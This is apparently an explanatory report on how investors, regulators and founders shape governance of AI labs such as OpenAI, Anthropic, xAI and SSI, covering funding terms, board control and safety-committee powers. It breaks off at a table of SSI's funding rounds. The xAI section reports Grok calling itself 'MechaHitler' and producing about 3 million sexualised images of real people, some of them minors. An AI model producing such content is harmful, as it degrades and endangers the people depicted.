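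In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not move to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, citing documents seen by *The New York Times*, wrote instead that the investment would turn into debt. Reuters' sources expected OpenAI to renegotiate the price at which the investors' convertible notes became shares.

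Under the first two versions, OpenAI could have ended up owing $6.6 billion. Under the third, it would have kept the cash but given up more of the company. At the round's $157 billion valuation, $6.6 billion bought about 4.2% of OpenAI. If the valuation had fallen back to its early 2024 level of $80 billion, the same money would have bought about 8%. The terms may also have varied by investor, since ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* attributes the right to renegotiate or take back money to only some of them.

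OpenAI had bargaining power in this round too. Investors were eager to take part, and OpenAI asked them not to fund its rivals.

### The plan OpenAI first proposed

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would stop overseeing the lab, but would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

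OpenAI said publicly that it wanted to restructure because it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the company.

### What the SoftBank deadline put at risk

SoftBank's financing was conditional on OpenAI recapitalising its "economic waterfall", according to SoftBank's March 2025 notice. A waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit, and OpenAI's included the profit caps. SoftBank set the deadline at the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. This was about nine months earlier than the previous round's deadline.

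News reports disagreed about how large the round would be if OpenAI missed the year-end deadline to restructure. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion*, reported that it could shrink to $20 billion. NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* gave a figure of $30 billion. The difference seems to come from the co-investors, since SoftBank's terms would still have required it to make its full reduced second payment of $10 billion even if they contributed another $10 billion.

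| What happens by the deadline | SoftBank pays | Co-investors pay | Total | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restructures | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | – |
| OpenAI does not, but co-investors still pay | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI does not, and co-investors stay out | $20 billion | Nothing | $20 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025, so losing $20 billion in funding would have equalled losing about 19 months of revenue. If the 2024 investors had also reclaimed their $6.6 billion when their own deadline passed, the total would have reached $26.6 billion.

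SoftBank's published condition covered how profits were divided but not who controlled the company. Many reports described it as a requirement to become a for-profit company, which implied that the nonprofit had to give up control. The distinction between profits and control mattered in May 2025, when OpenAI changed its plan.

### Why the nonprofit kept control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round. Delaware and California both oversaw OpenAI's nonprofit, which was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Former OpenAI employees and other charities asked both states to block the restructuring.

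On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. OpenAI's own account supports the attorneys general, who each had a reason to claim credit.

The revised plan still replaced the profit caps with ordinary shares. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were competing.

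Altman also thought the compromise would satisfy investors. He told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" as a fully normal company, but that the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Some investors liked the business but did not care about the mission, and he was "happy not to have their money".

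SoftBank agreed to the compromise the following week. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed" and repeated the year-end deadline, NBC DFW reported. This is the best evidence that SoftBank cared more about the terms of its shares than about removing the nonprofit. SoftBank may instead have preferred the original plan but seen that the regulators would not accept it.

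### What the attorneys general required

Both states agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions. Besides the Foundation's powers over the board and releases, and the rule that directors weigh only the mission in safety decisions, the memorandum with the California Attorney General sets several conditions that bear on safety:

- The company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the safety committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
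- The committee's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors, plus anything further they receive on safety.
- The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office at least every quarter.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review certain major changes, such as a change of control, and charge OpenAI for reasonable costs.

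Several of these conditions protect powers the committee already had. Its authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general mainly stopped OpenAI from weakening or moving the committee during the restructuring.

The Foundation could still give up its control later. Its powers last only while it holds its special Class N shares, and its board decides whether to keep them. California gets advance notice of a major change but has no explicit veto. The state would probably have to go to court to block the change, and under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

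Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieved. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, called the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt deployments "silver linings".

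Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The safety committee's two formal requests for delays weaken his argument, although the public does not know how much those delays cost OpenAI or whether its managers resisted them.

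### What the investors got

| | Before the restructuring | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on investors' returns | A fixed multiple of their investment | None |
| Value created above the limit | Goes to the nonprofit | Goes to all shareholders |
| What SoftBank holds | Rights that can convert into shares | Preferred shares, which become common shares if OpenAI lists |
| Who appoints the board | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
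| Who runs the safety committee | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |

The new shares made a stock market listing much easier, because buyers would no longer have to work out how much the caps might limit their profit. SoftBank also received a liquidation preference equal to its investment, which protects it if the company is sold at a low price.

The nonprofit gave up its claim to all returns above the caps. In return, it received shares worth about $130 billion at the time and the warrant for further shares. It would have done better under the old rules only if OpenAI became valuable enough for the caps to apply to most investors. OpenAI had this case in mind when it created the caps, since it expected AGI to produce enormous profits.

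Of the investors' gains, the removal of the profit caps probably matters most for safety. Investors now profit from every further rise in OpenAI's value, however large, so they have more reason to support risky plans that might produce one. But they gained no new formal way to push for those plans. A director who delayed a model to satisfy the safety committee could not lawfully consider the cost to SoftBank.

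### Did SoftBank cause the restructuring?

SoftBank did not give OpenAI the idea to restructure. Reuters reported talks about changing the structure in September 2024, and OpenAI published its first plan three months before SoftBank set its deadline. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the effort back to the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The dismissal gave OpenAI's managers a reason to want a weaker nonprofit regardless of what investors asked for.

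But OpenAI's wish to convert depended partly on its investors. Its main public argument for the first plan was that investors wanted ordinary shares. In the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, board chair Bret Taylor testified that SoftBank and Thrive had both made their investments conditional on restructuring, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Taylor had a reason to present the restructuring as necessary, because OpenAI was defending it in court. SoftBank's written terms confirm at least what he said about SoftBank.

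The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI needed to restructure or whether restructuring was consistent with its charitable purpose.

SoftBank's clearest effect was probably on timing. Without SoftBank's deadline, OpenAI could have negotiated until October 2026 before the earlier investors had a right to reclaim their money. Instead, it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Altman might have wanted to move that quickly anyway, since OpenAI needed to keep raising money, but the deadline meant OpenAI could lose $20 billion by waiting.

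The deadline may also have helped Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed. In May 2025, Microsoft was the main investor that had not approved the plan, and the two companies were rewriting their partnership. Goto acknowledged that other parties might intervene and that this was "out of our control". A prolonged stalemate would have cost OpenAI money that Microsoft had no duty to replace. No public evidence shows how much the deadline contributed to Microsoft's eventual stake and licence.

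The attorneys general were in a similar position. They had no deadline of their own and could keep asking for concessions as SoftBank's deadline approached. When an investor sets a condition to speed up a company, it can therefore give more power to anyone else whose approval the company needs, including a regulator that wants stronger safety rules.

SoftBank's threat to withhold money became less convincing over the year. In March it had agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion, or $300 billion including the new money. By October OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so cutting the investment would have meant giving up shares at well below their current value. OpenAI could also have replaced the money by selling a smaller stake, since $20 billion bought about 6.7% of the company at the March valuation but would have bought only 4% at $500 billion. However, other investors would probably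 also have asked OpenAI to remove the caps, and the higher valuation may have reflected an expectation that it would.

The evidence is consistent with investors as a group pushing OpenAI to remove the caps, SoftBank making it hurry, and the attorneys general keeping the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI would have had much less reason to abandon the caps without pressure from investors. If the attorneys general had not been involved, it would probably have followed its December 2024 plan, and the safety committee might have answered to the company's own board.

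### The next $30 billion

The first investment left SoftBank with about 11% of OpenAI. Two months after completing it, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, this time without a condition about OpenAI's structure. SoftBank's February 2026 notice mentions only "customary closing conditions", which usually cover matters such as legal approvals and the accuracy of the company's statements.

| Payment | Amount | SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI |
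|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | – | $34.6 billion |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $44.6 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $54.6 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $64.6 billion |

SoftBank's November results show that it made all three payments and owned about 13% of OpenAI, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank covered the third payment with a September bond sale.

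SoftBank had little room to press OpenAI between payments because the dates were fixed. No published term would have let SoftBank withhold the money if a model was delayed. The one published exception to the dates favoured OpenAI, because a stock market listing could have brought the second and third payments forward. Both payments would also buy shares at the valuation agreed in February.

SoftBank's last $30 billion was 46% of everything it had invested in OpenAI, but it bought only about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation. The rest of SoftBank's 13% stake came from earlier investments at lower valuations.

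SoftBank says its mission is to realise "Artificial Super Intelligence", and its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said the 2026 investment would "accelerate OpenAI's research". If SoftBank tried to influence a release decision, it would therefore be more likely to argue for speed than for delay. It has now paid everything it promised under both deals, so it can no longer threaten to withhold a scheduled payment, but it can still refuse to join a new round.

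## Do sovereign funds gain a say over the labs they finance?

State-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore hold shares in American labs, but none of them can choose a director of OpenAI or Anthropic. They could still influence a lab when it needs their money for a funding round, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026. Gulf states also want data centres and access to advanced models, so any pressure from them is more likely to concern who can use a model and where it runs than when it is released.

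### Which funds invested in which labs

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

| Fund | Lab | Known investments |
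|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Joined the 2025 round; co-led the March 2026 round |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Co-led Series G; joined Series H; bought shares in the listing |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | xAI | Joined the $20 billion round of early 2026 |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Invested in 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined Series F |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the December 2024 round |
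| HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund | xAI | Put $3 billion into the $20 billion round |
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic | Joined Series F; led Series G with Coatue; co-led Series H |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Joined Series H |

None of these funds is publicly known to have a board seat, a board observer or a veto at a lab. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its holding became SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged.

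A fund can co-lead a round without supplying much of the money. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, but less than $9 billion of it came from institutions other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so MGX's share was at most about 7%. Shortly before Anthropic's Series G, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million would have been 3% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised.

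### Why the exact stakes are hard to find

Private companies rarely publish what each investor owns. Once a company lists in the United States, it must name holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, but a fund can invest billions in a lab worth over $1 trillion and stay far below that level.

State money also reaches the labs through several vehicles. Mubadala invests directly and through MGX, which also manages money for others. MGX's first fund raised $49 billion from backers that included institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI and SpaceX among the fund's 14 investments. A share MGX holds may therefore belong partly to an American or European institution,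 although MGX decides what to do with it.

The published figures reveal little about MGX's stake in Anthropic. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the gain on the stake at about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November. The stake must have been worth at least that much, so MGX owned at least 206 million shares, or about 1.5% of the company. If all of these were Class A shares, they would carry about 1% of the general vote.

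An investment of hundreds of millions in Series G could not have produced a gain that large. Judging by Anthropic's valuations, a share from that round was worth roughly four times its original price by 19 November, so even $900 million invested then would have gained about $2.7 billion. Shares from later rounds had gained less. Either MGX invested much more than the February report suggested, or it also held older, cheaper shares.

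Published accounts disagree about those older shares. EnterpriseAM described the Qatar Investment Authority as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before Series G, but Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake. UAE Perspectives (2026) mentions a 2024 investment by Mubadala. Mubadala may have passed its shares to MGX, which would fit all three accounts if the earlier investment was little known.

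### Data centres and diplomacy

Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12% of its economic output by 2030, while the UAE's target for 2031 is 40%. Both countries need chips, data centres and advanced models to come close to these targets, and a vote at a lab's shareholder meeting would not give them any of these.

Stargate UAE is the largest project of this kind involving OpenAI. It is a planned 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that could grow to 5 gigawatts. G42 is developing the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of about $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running by the end of 2026.

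The project is part of the AI Acceleration Partnership, which the American and UAE governments agreed to in 2025. As a condition of that agreement, the UAE committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The condition does not require anyone to buy shares in a lab.

No publicly known contract term links MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares to the Abu Dhabi campus or gives MGX priority access to OpenAI's models. But G42 helped found MGX and is also building the campus, so people on the UAE side could easily raise the investment and the campus together. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon personally reviewed and endorsed MGX's large investments, including the one in OpenAI.

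Suppose OpenAI's safety committee decided that a new model's weights were too dangerous to store outside the United States. Running the model in Abu Dhabi would require a copy of the weights there, so the decision would make the campus less useful to its hosts. If MGX was considering another investment at the time, OpenAI's managers would have a financial reason to look for a compromise.

OpenAI would not lose much computing power if the UAE responded by restricting its use of the campus. The first 200 megawatts equal about 3% of the 7 gigawatts of Nvidia and Amazon capacity that OpenAI announced in February 2026. The full 1-gigawatt cluster would equal about 14% and would be much harder to replace quickly.

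MGX is also becoming a supplier of computing capacity in other countries. With partners, it bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. In France, Mistral will have priority access to a planned campus that MGX partly owns. MGX also profits indirectly when Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, because MGX owns SpaceX shares.

### Amodei's message about Gulf money

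Anthropic at first refused investment from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor. In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would now seek money from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) calls this an ethical reversal.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei sought investment from the Middle East because he estimated that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He accepted that the investments would "enrich dictators", although he had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

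Amodei also said in the message that he wanted purely financial investment, The American Bazaar reported, presumably meaning that investors would get shares but no other concessions. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, and he named only the UAE and Qatar in the message.

Anthropic acted on the plan within about six weeks, when the Qatar Investment Authority joined its Series F. MGX joined Series G and Series H. Anthropic named no Saudi fund among its Series H investors.

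Anthropic seems to have kept to the limit so far. It is not among the companies developing the Abu Dhabi campus, and the new computing agreements it described alongside Series H were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. MGX said its money would support research into safety and interpretability (how models produce their answers). That statement closely follows Anthropic's description of the round, so it is weak evidence of what MGX would want if safety work delayed a product.

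A lab can become dependent on an investor despite a ban on side agreements. If Amodei was right that Anthropic would struggle to keep up without Gulf capital, its managers had a reason to avoid upsetting Gulf investors even if no contract required it. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic's listing has raised $117 billion, more than the lower end of his estimate of the capital available in the whole Middle East.

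### How American law limits foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technologies or sensitive personal data, and the frontier labs are probably among them. The law covers these investments if they bring rights like those described earlier, such as an observer's seat or access to non-public technical information, but the right to vote shares does not count.

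The committee can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Government-owned investors face stricter filing rules in some cases, such as when they acquire at least 25% of the voting rights in one of these companies.

Suppose a Gulf fund pays $5 billion for 1% of a lab. If it receives only shares and financial statements, the deal probably falls outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if the shares carry votes. If the fund also gets the right to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities before each release, the committee could review the deal, because those results are technical information. Both sides can avoid the delay and uncertainty of a review by leaving that right out.

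The rules therefore discourage sovereign funds from asking for the rights that would help them judge a safety decision. Without those rights, a fund would have little private evidence about whether a lab was moving too fast, and no board seat from which to argue for a quicker release.

The rules do less to limit informal influence. A fund acquires no new right in the company by hinting that it may not invest again. A contract for a data centre in Abu Dhabi also isn't normally an investment in an American business. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it examined a particular funding round.

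Export controls cover some of what foreign-investment review misses. American companies need a licence to send the most advanced chips to the UAE, and Hancock reports that the Abu Dhabi campus received its first shipment of Nvidia chips only in May 2026. The US government can therefore slow the project however much MGX has paid for its shares.

The US government has also restricted access to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to AllMind. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls 18 days later, then restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. MGX had invested in Anthropic's Series H two weeks before the order, but the investment did not secure it continued access.

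### Patient money or growing leverage?

Sovereign funds have good reasons to leave release decisions to the labs. Most can wait many years for returns, so a delay of a few months should matter less to them than to a venture fund. MGX also owns shares in three competing labs. If Anthropic delayed a model and customers moved to OpenAI, MGX would lose on one holding and gain on another. Public accounts of MGX's board meetings cover revenue growth and valuations but not particular models.

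MGX may want to sell its shares sooner than a fund that invests only its own state's money, because the outside investors in its first fund will eventually expect their money back. GIC, by contrast, describes its investment in Anthropic as part of a "lifecycle" approach, which suggests that it plans to stay invested through several stages of the company's growth (GIC, 2026).

The case for worrying about state influence is strongest at OpenAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion from a group of UAE funds, including MGX. At $10 billion, the group would have supplied a third of the planned $30 billion but owned only about 0.7% of the company. Its refusal to invest could have left OpenAI's budget well short, even though its shares would have given it almost no voting power.

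OpenAI tried to limit the investors' bargaining power by presenting a valuation of $1.4 trillion as fixed and choosing no lead investor, who would normally negotiate the price. It still had to cut both the price and the size of the round within weeks. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that the UAE group was expected to be the largest investor, committing billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions.

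There is no public sign that the UAE group asked for anything beyond shares. But OpenAI's delay in listing, which it attributed to its focus on AI safety, left it more dependent on private investors in the meantime.

A Gulf government would gain little from a model being released a month earlier if the lab refused to offer it there. It would have more reason to object if a lab kept its most capable models for American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after the June order. A lab cannot lift such a restriction in exchange for investment while the US government requires it, but an investor could ask for an exception if the restriction were the lab's own safety policy.

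## Who can overrule Elon Musk at xAI?

No outside shareholder can overrule Musk. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and he casts about 82% of SpaceX's votes. Governments have more power over Grok than its investors do. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people, lawmakers and regulators applied the most visible pressure, and xAI restricted the chatbot in January 2026.

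### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

xAI's backers included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, the fund manager Fidelity, the chipmaker Nvidia, and state funds such as MGX and Qatar's. Musk's car company, Tesla, put $2 billion into a $20 billion round that xAI announced in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). None of these investors could outvote Musk, who held a majority of xAI's votes throughout, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus of June 2026.

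In March 2025, xAI bought the social network X, which Musk also controlled, for $33 billion in new xAI shares. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion. On those figures, xAI's existing investors kept about 71% of the combined company and X's owners received the rest.

SpaceX bought xAI ten months later, also with shares. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reported that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. At those values, xAI's owners were due a fifth of the combined company. Wang reported in *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* that each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and that some executives could choose $75.46 in cash per share instead.

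The price for xAI came from its January funding round, which valued it at $230 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the Turkish news site Harici. Adding the $20 billion raised in that round gives $250 billion. Tesla's holding fits this explanation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) reports that Tesla holds 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, a count that reflects a later five-for-one split. At the merger price, those shares were worth almost exactly the $2 billion Tesla had paid.

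SpaceX's price had risen faster than xAI's. SpaceX's previous share sale had valued it at $800 billion, and at that price xAI's owners would have received about 24% of the combined company instead of 20%, a difference worth almost $50 billion. Growth at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, may have justified the higher price, but Musk controlled both companies, so two independent parties never negotiated it.

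SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each in its initial public offering in June, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. SpaceX announced that the banks then used their option to buy another 83 million shares. An investor with 1% of xAI just before the merger ended up with about 0.18% of SpaceX and less than 0.04% of its votes. At $135 a share, though, that stake was worth 28% more than at the merger.

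### Musk's votes

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The table shows estimates for the time of the listing, based on the share counts in the prospectus.

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 46% | 82% |
| Valor, an investment firm | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| HUMAIN, if it paid the same price as Tesla | 0.2% | 0.04% |
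| Tesla | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Musk's 46% stake includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he will keep only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote them, and they carry about 20% of all the votes. Without them, he owns about 36% of the company.

The board has eight directors. Class B holders elect 51% of them, which rounds up to five, and all shareholders vote together on the other three. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can choose the entire board.

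The board cannot dismiss Musk, because the charter allows only a majority of the Class B votes to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Sen, Kerber and McGee, writing for Reuters in May 2026, concluded that only Musk could fire himself. OpenAI's board, by contrast, removed Sam Altman in 2023, although he returned within days.

Musk could sell most of his shares and still have this protection. Other people hold about 480 million Class B shares, and he needs only slightly more than that, less than 4% of the company, to outvote them. Class B shares usually become Class A shares when sold, so an outsider who bought them would usually not get a vote on the five directors elected by Class B holders.

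### What Google and other shareholders can do

Google's stake in SpaceX was worth about $94 billion in July 2026. At the listing price, that would be about 5% of the company and 1% of the votes. The true figures may be lower, because the prospectus does not list Google among holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares.

Donald Harrison, a Google executive, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015, where he can question managers and argue against a decision before SpaceX announces it. But he holds one of the five Class B seats, so Musk can remove him at any time without giving a reason. Google's Gemini also competes with Grok, so Musk has reason to distrust Google's advice on when to release a model.

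Valor has closer ties to xAI. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, holds another Class B seat on the board, and its funds held SpaceX shares worth about $68 billion at the listing price. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts totaling $20.2 billion, so it earns money from xAI's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder.

Shareholders who cannot win a vote sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, they need 3% of the shares to do this, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* had earlier put the figure at $37 billion, based on the merger valuation.

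Valor's funds together own enough shares to sue, but Valor has a board seat and $20.2 billion in contracts to protect. Smaller shareholders could pool their shares to reach the 3% needed to sue, but they would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Releasing a model after careless testing would probably not meet that standard. SpaceX's bylaws also send most disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback, and bar class actions unless SpaceX agrees to them.

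A shareholder could instead propose a vote, for example on whether SpaceX should publish Grok's safety tests. The prospectus gives two versions of the rule. One requires the proposer to own 3% of the voting shares, and the other requires either 3% or $1 million worth, which many funds could afford. Both require the proposer to hold the shares for six months and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The proposer would have to ask Musk for support to meet the 67% requirement, and he has enough votes to defeat the proposal alone.

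Some large investors objected to these terms before the listing. In a letter on 13 May, described in Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the Californian pension fund CalPERS called them "novel and extreme". They criticised the permanent extra votes, the limits on removing Musk, the restrictions on lawsuits and his holding three top jobs at once. According to Fortune, they estimated that Musk would have 79% of the votes, slightly less than the final figure.

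SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June still contained all these terms. The pension funds could refuse to buy the shares, but SpaceX found enough other buyers.

### What xAI's early investors lost and gained

Before the merger, xAI's investors had leverage because the company needed outside money for its next funding round. They have lost most of that leverage now that SpaceX can fund Grok from the listing proceeds and Starlink's income.

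The investors probably lost their contractual rights as well. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary, so any veto or right to see private accounts that its investors had negotiated now serves little purpose. SpaceX also converted its remaining preferred shares into common shares at the listing, which ended any liquidation preference. An older agreement with SpaceX investors, including Google and Valor, is still in force, but the prospectus describes only rights under it that help them register their shares for sale.

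In return, xAI's investors can sell on the stock market. Most outside holders had to wait up to 180 days, until about 8 December 2026, although SpaceX released some of their shares earlier. Others agreed to keep part of their holdings until after the results for the second quarter of 2027. Heavy selling would reduce Musk's wealth, which might get his attention, but he would have as much power as before.

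They also get public accounts and warnings about legal risks, which a private company can keep confidential. SpaceX disclosed in its filing that it had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from lawsuits, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), which links the sum to Grok's images. Investors usually learn of such costs only after the product has caused harm, too late to influence its release.

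### Who made xAI restrict Grok?

Grok caused a scandal in July 2025 when it called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Its images did more direct harm to individuals some months later, when users had it edit pictures of women, and sometimes minors, to show them in revealing clothes or degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated about 3 million sexualised images, according to the Reuters report *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (The Star, 2026). Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

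American lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. Authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere opened investigations. In January 2026, xAI said it had begun blocking requests for sexualised images of real people, and that it stopped users from making them where they were illegal.

The timing suggests that outside pressure forced the change, though it does not show whose pressure mattered most. xAI's reference to places where the images were illegal suggests it was responding to regulators. The app stores could have acted faster, since removing Grok would have immediately stopped new phone users from installing it, while an investigation can take years. Advertisers also had some leverage, because most have no long-term commitment to X, but it is unclear whether they used it.

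Investors were putting more money into xAI at about the time of the Grok scandal. SpaceX then paid the full price set by the January round, so the scandal did not visibly lower xAI's value. The pension funds' letter came four months later, and Truth on the Market's list of the letter's main objections does not mention Grok. Other investors may have complained to Musk privately.

The January restrictions left some risky features in place. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX was still warning investors in May that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit or misleading content. The company also acknowledged allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexualised images of children, according to *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

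Google has much more power over Grok through its app store than through its votes in SpaceX. But removing Grok from the store could lower the value of Google's SpaceX shares, and Musk could accuse Google of suppressing a competitor.

xAI's merger with SpaceX may have made governments' threats more effective, because SpaceX has more to lose than xAI did. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and Starlink needs permission from each country where it operates. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, even though SpaceX did not own X at the time. Now that one company owns Grok, X and Starlink, a government angry about Grok has a clearer reason to pressure the satellite business. Shareholders who bought SpaceX for its rockets and satellites therefore have a financial reason to want a safer Grok, but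 they would have to persuade Musk.

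## How do the founders of newer labs limit investors' power?

Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly has more votes on its board than all the other directors combined. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever runs, has promised to shield its research from commercial pressure, but the public does not know who holds its votes. Venture funds invested billions in both labs before either had much to sell. Both labs still depend on outsiders for money and chips, and both have lost co-founders to richer rivals.

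### Who has paid for the two labs?

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and Sutskever its chief scientist. In April 2025, when Murati was trying to raise her first $2 billion, Fortune (2025) wrote that "the OpenAI name commands venture dollars".

| Lab | Date | Amount | Valuation with the new money | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
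| SSI | Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia |
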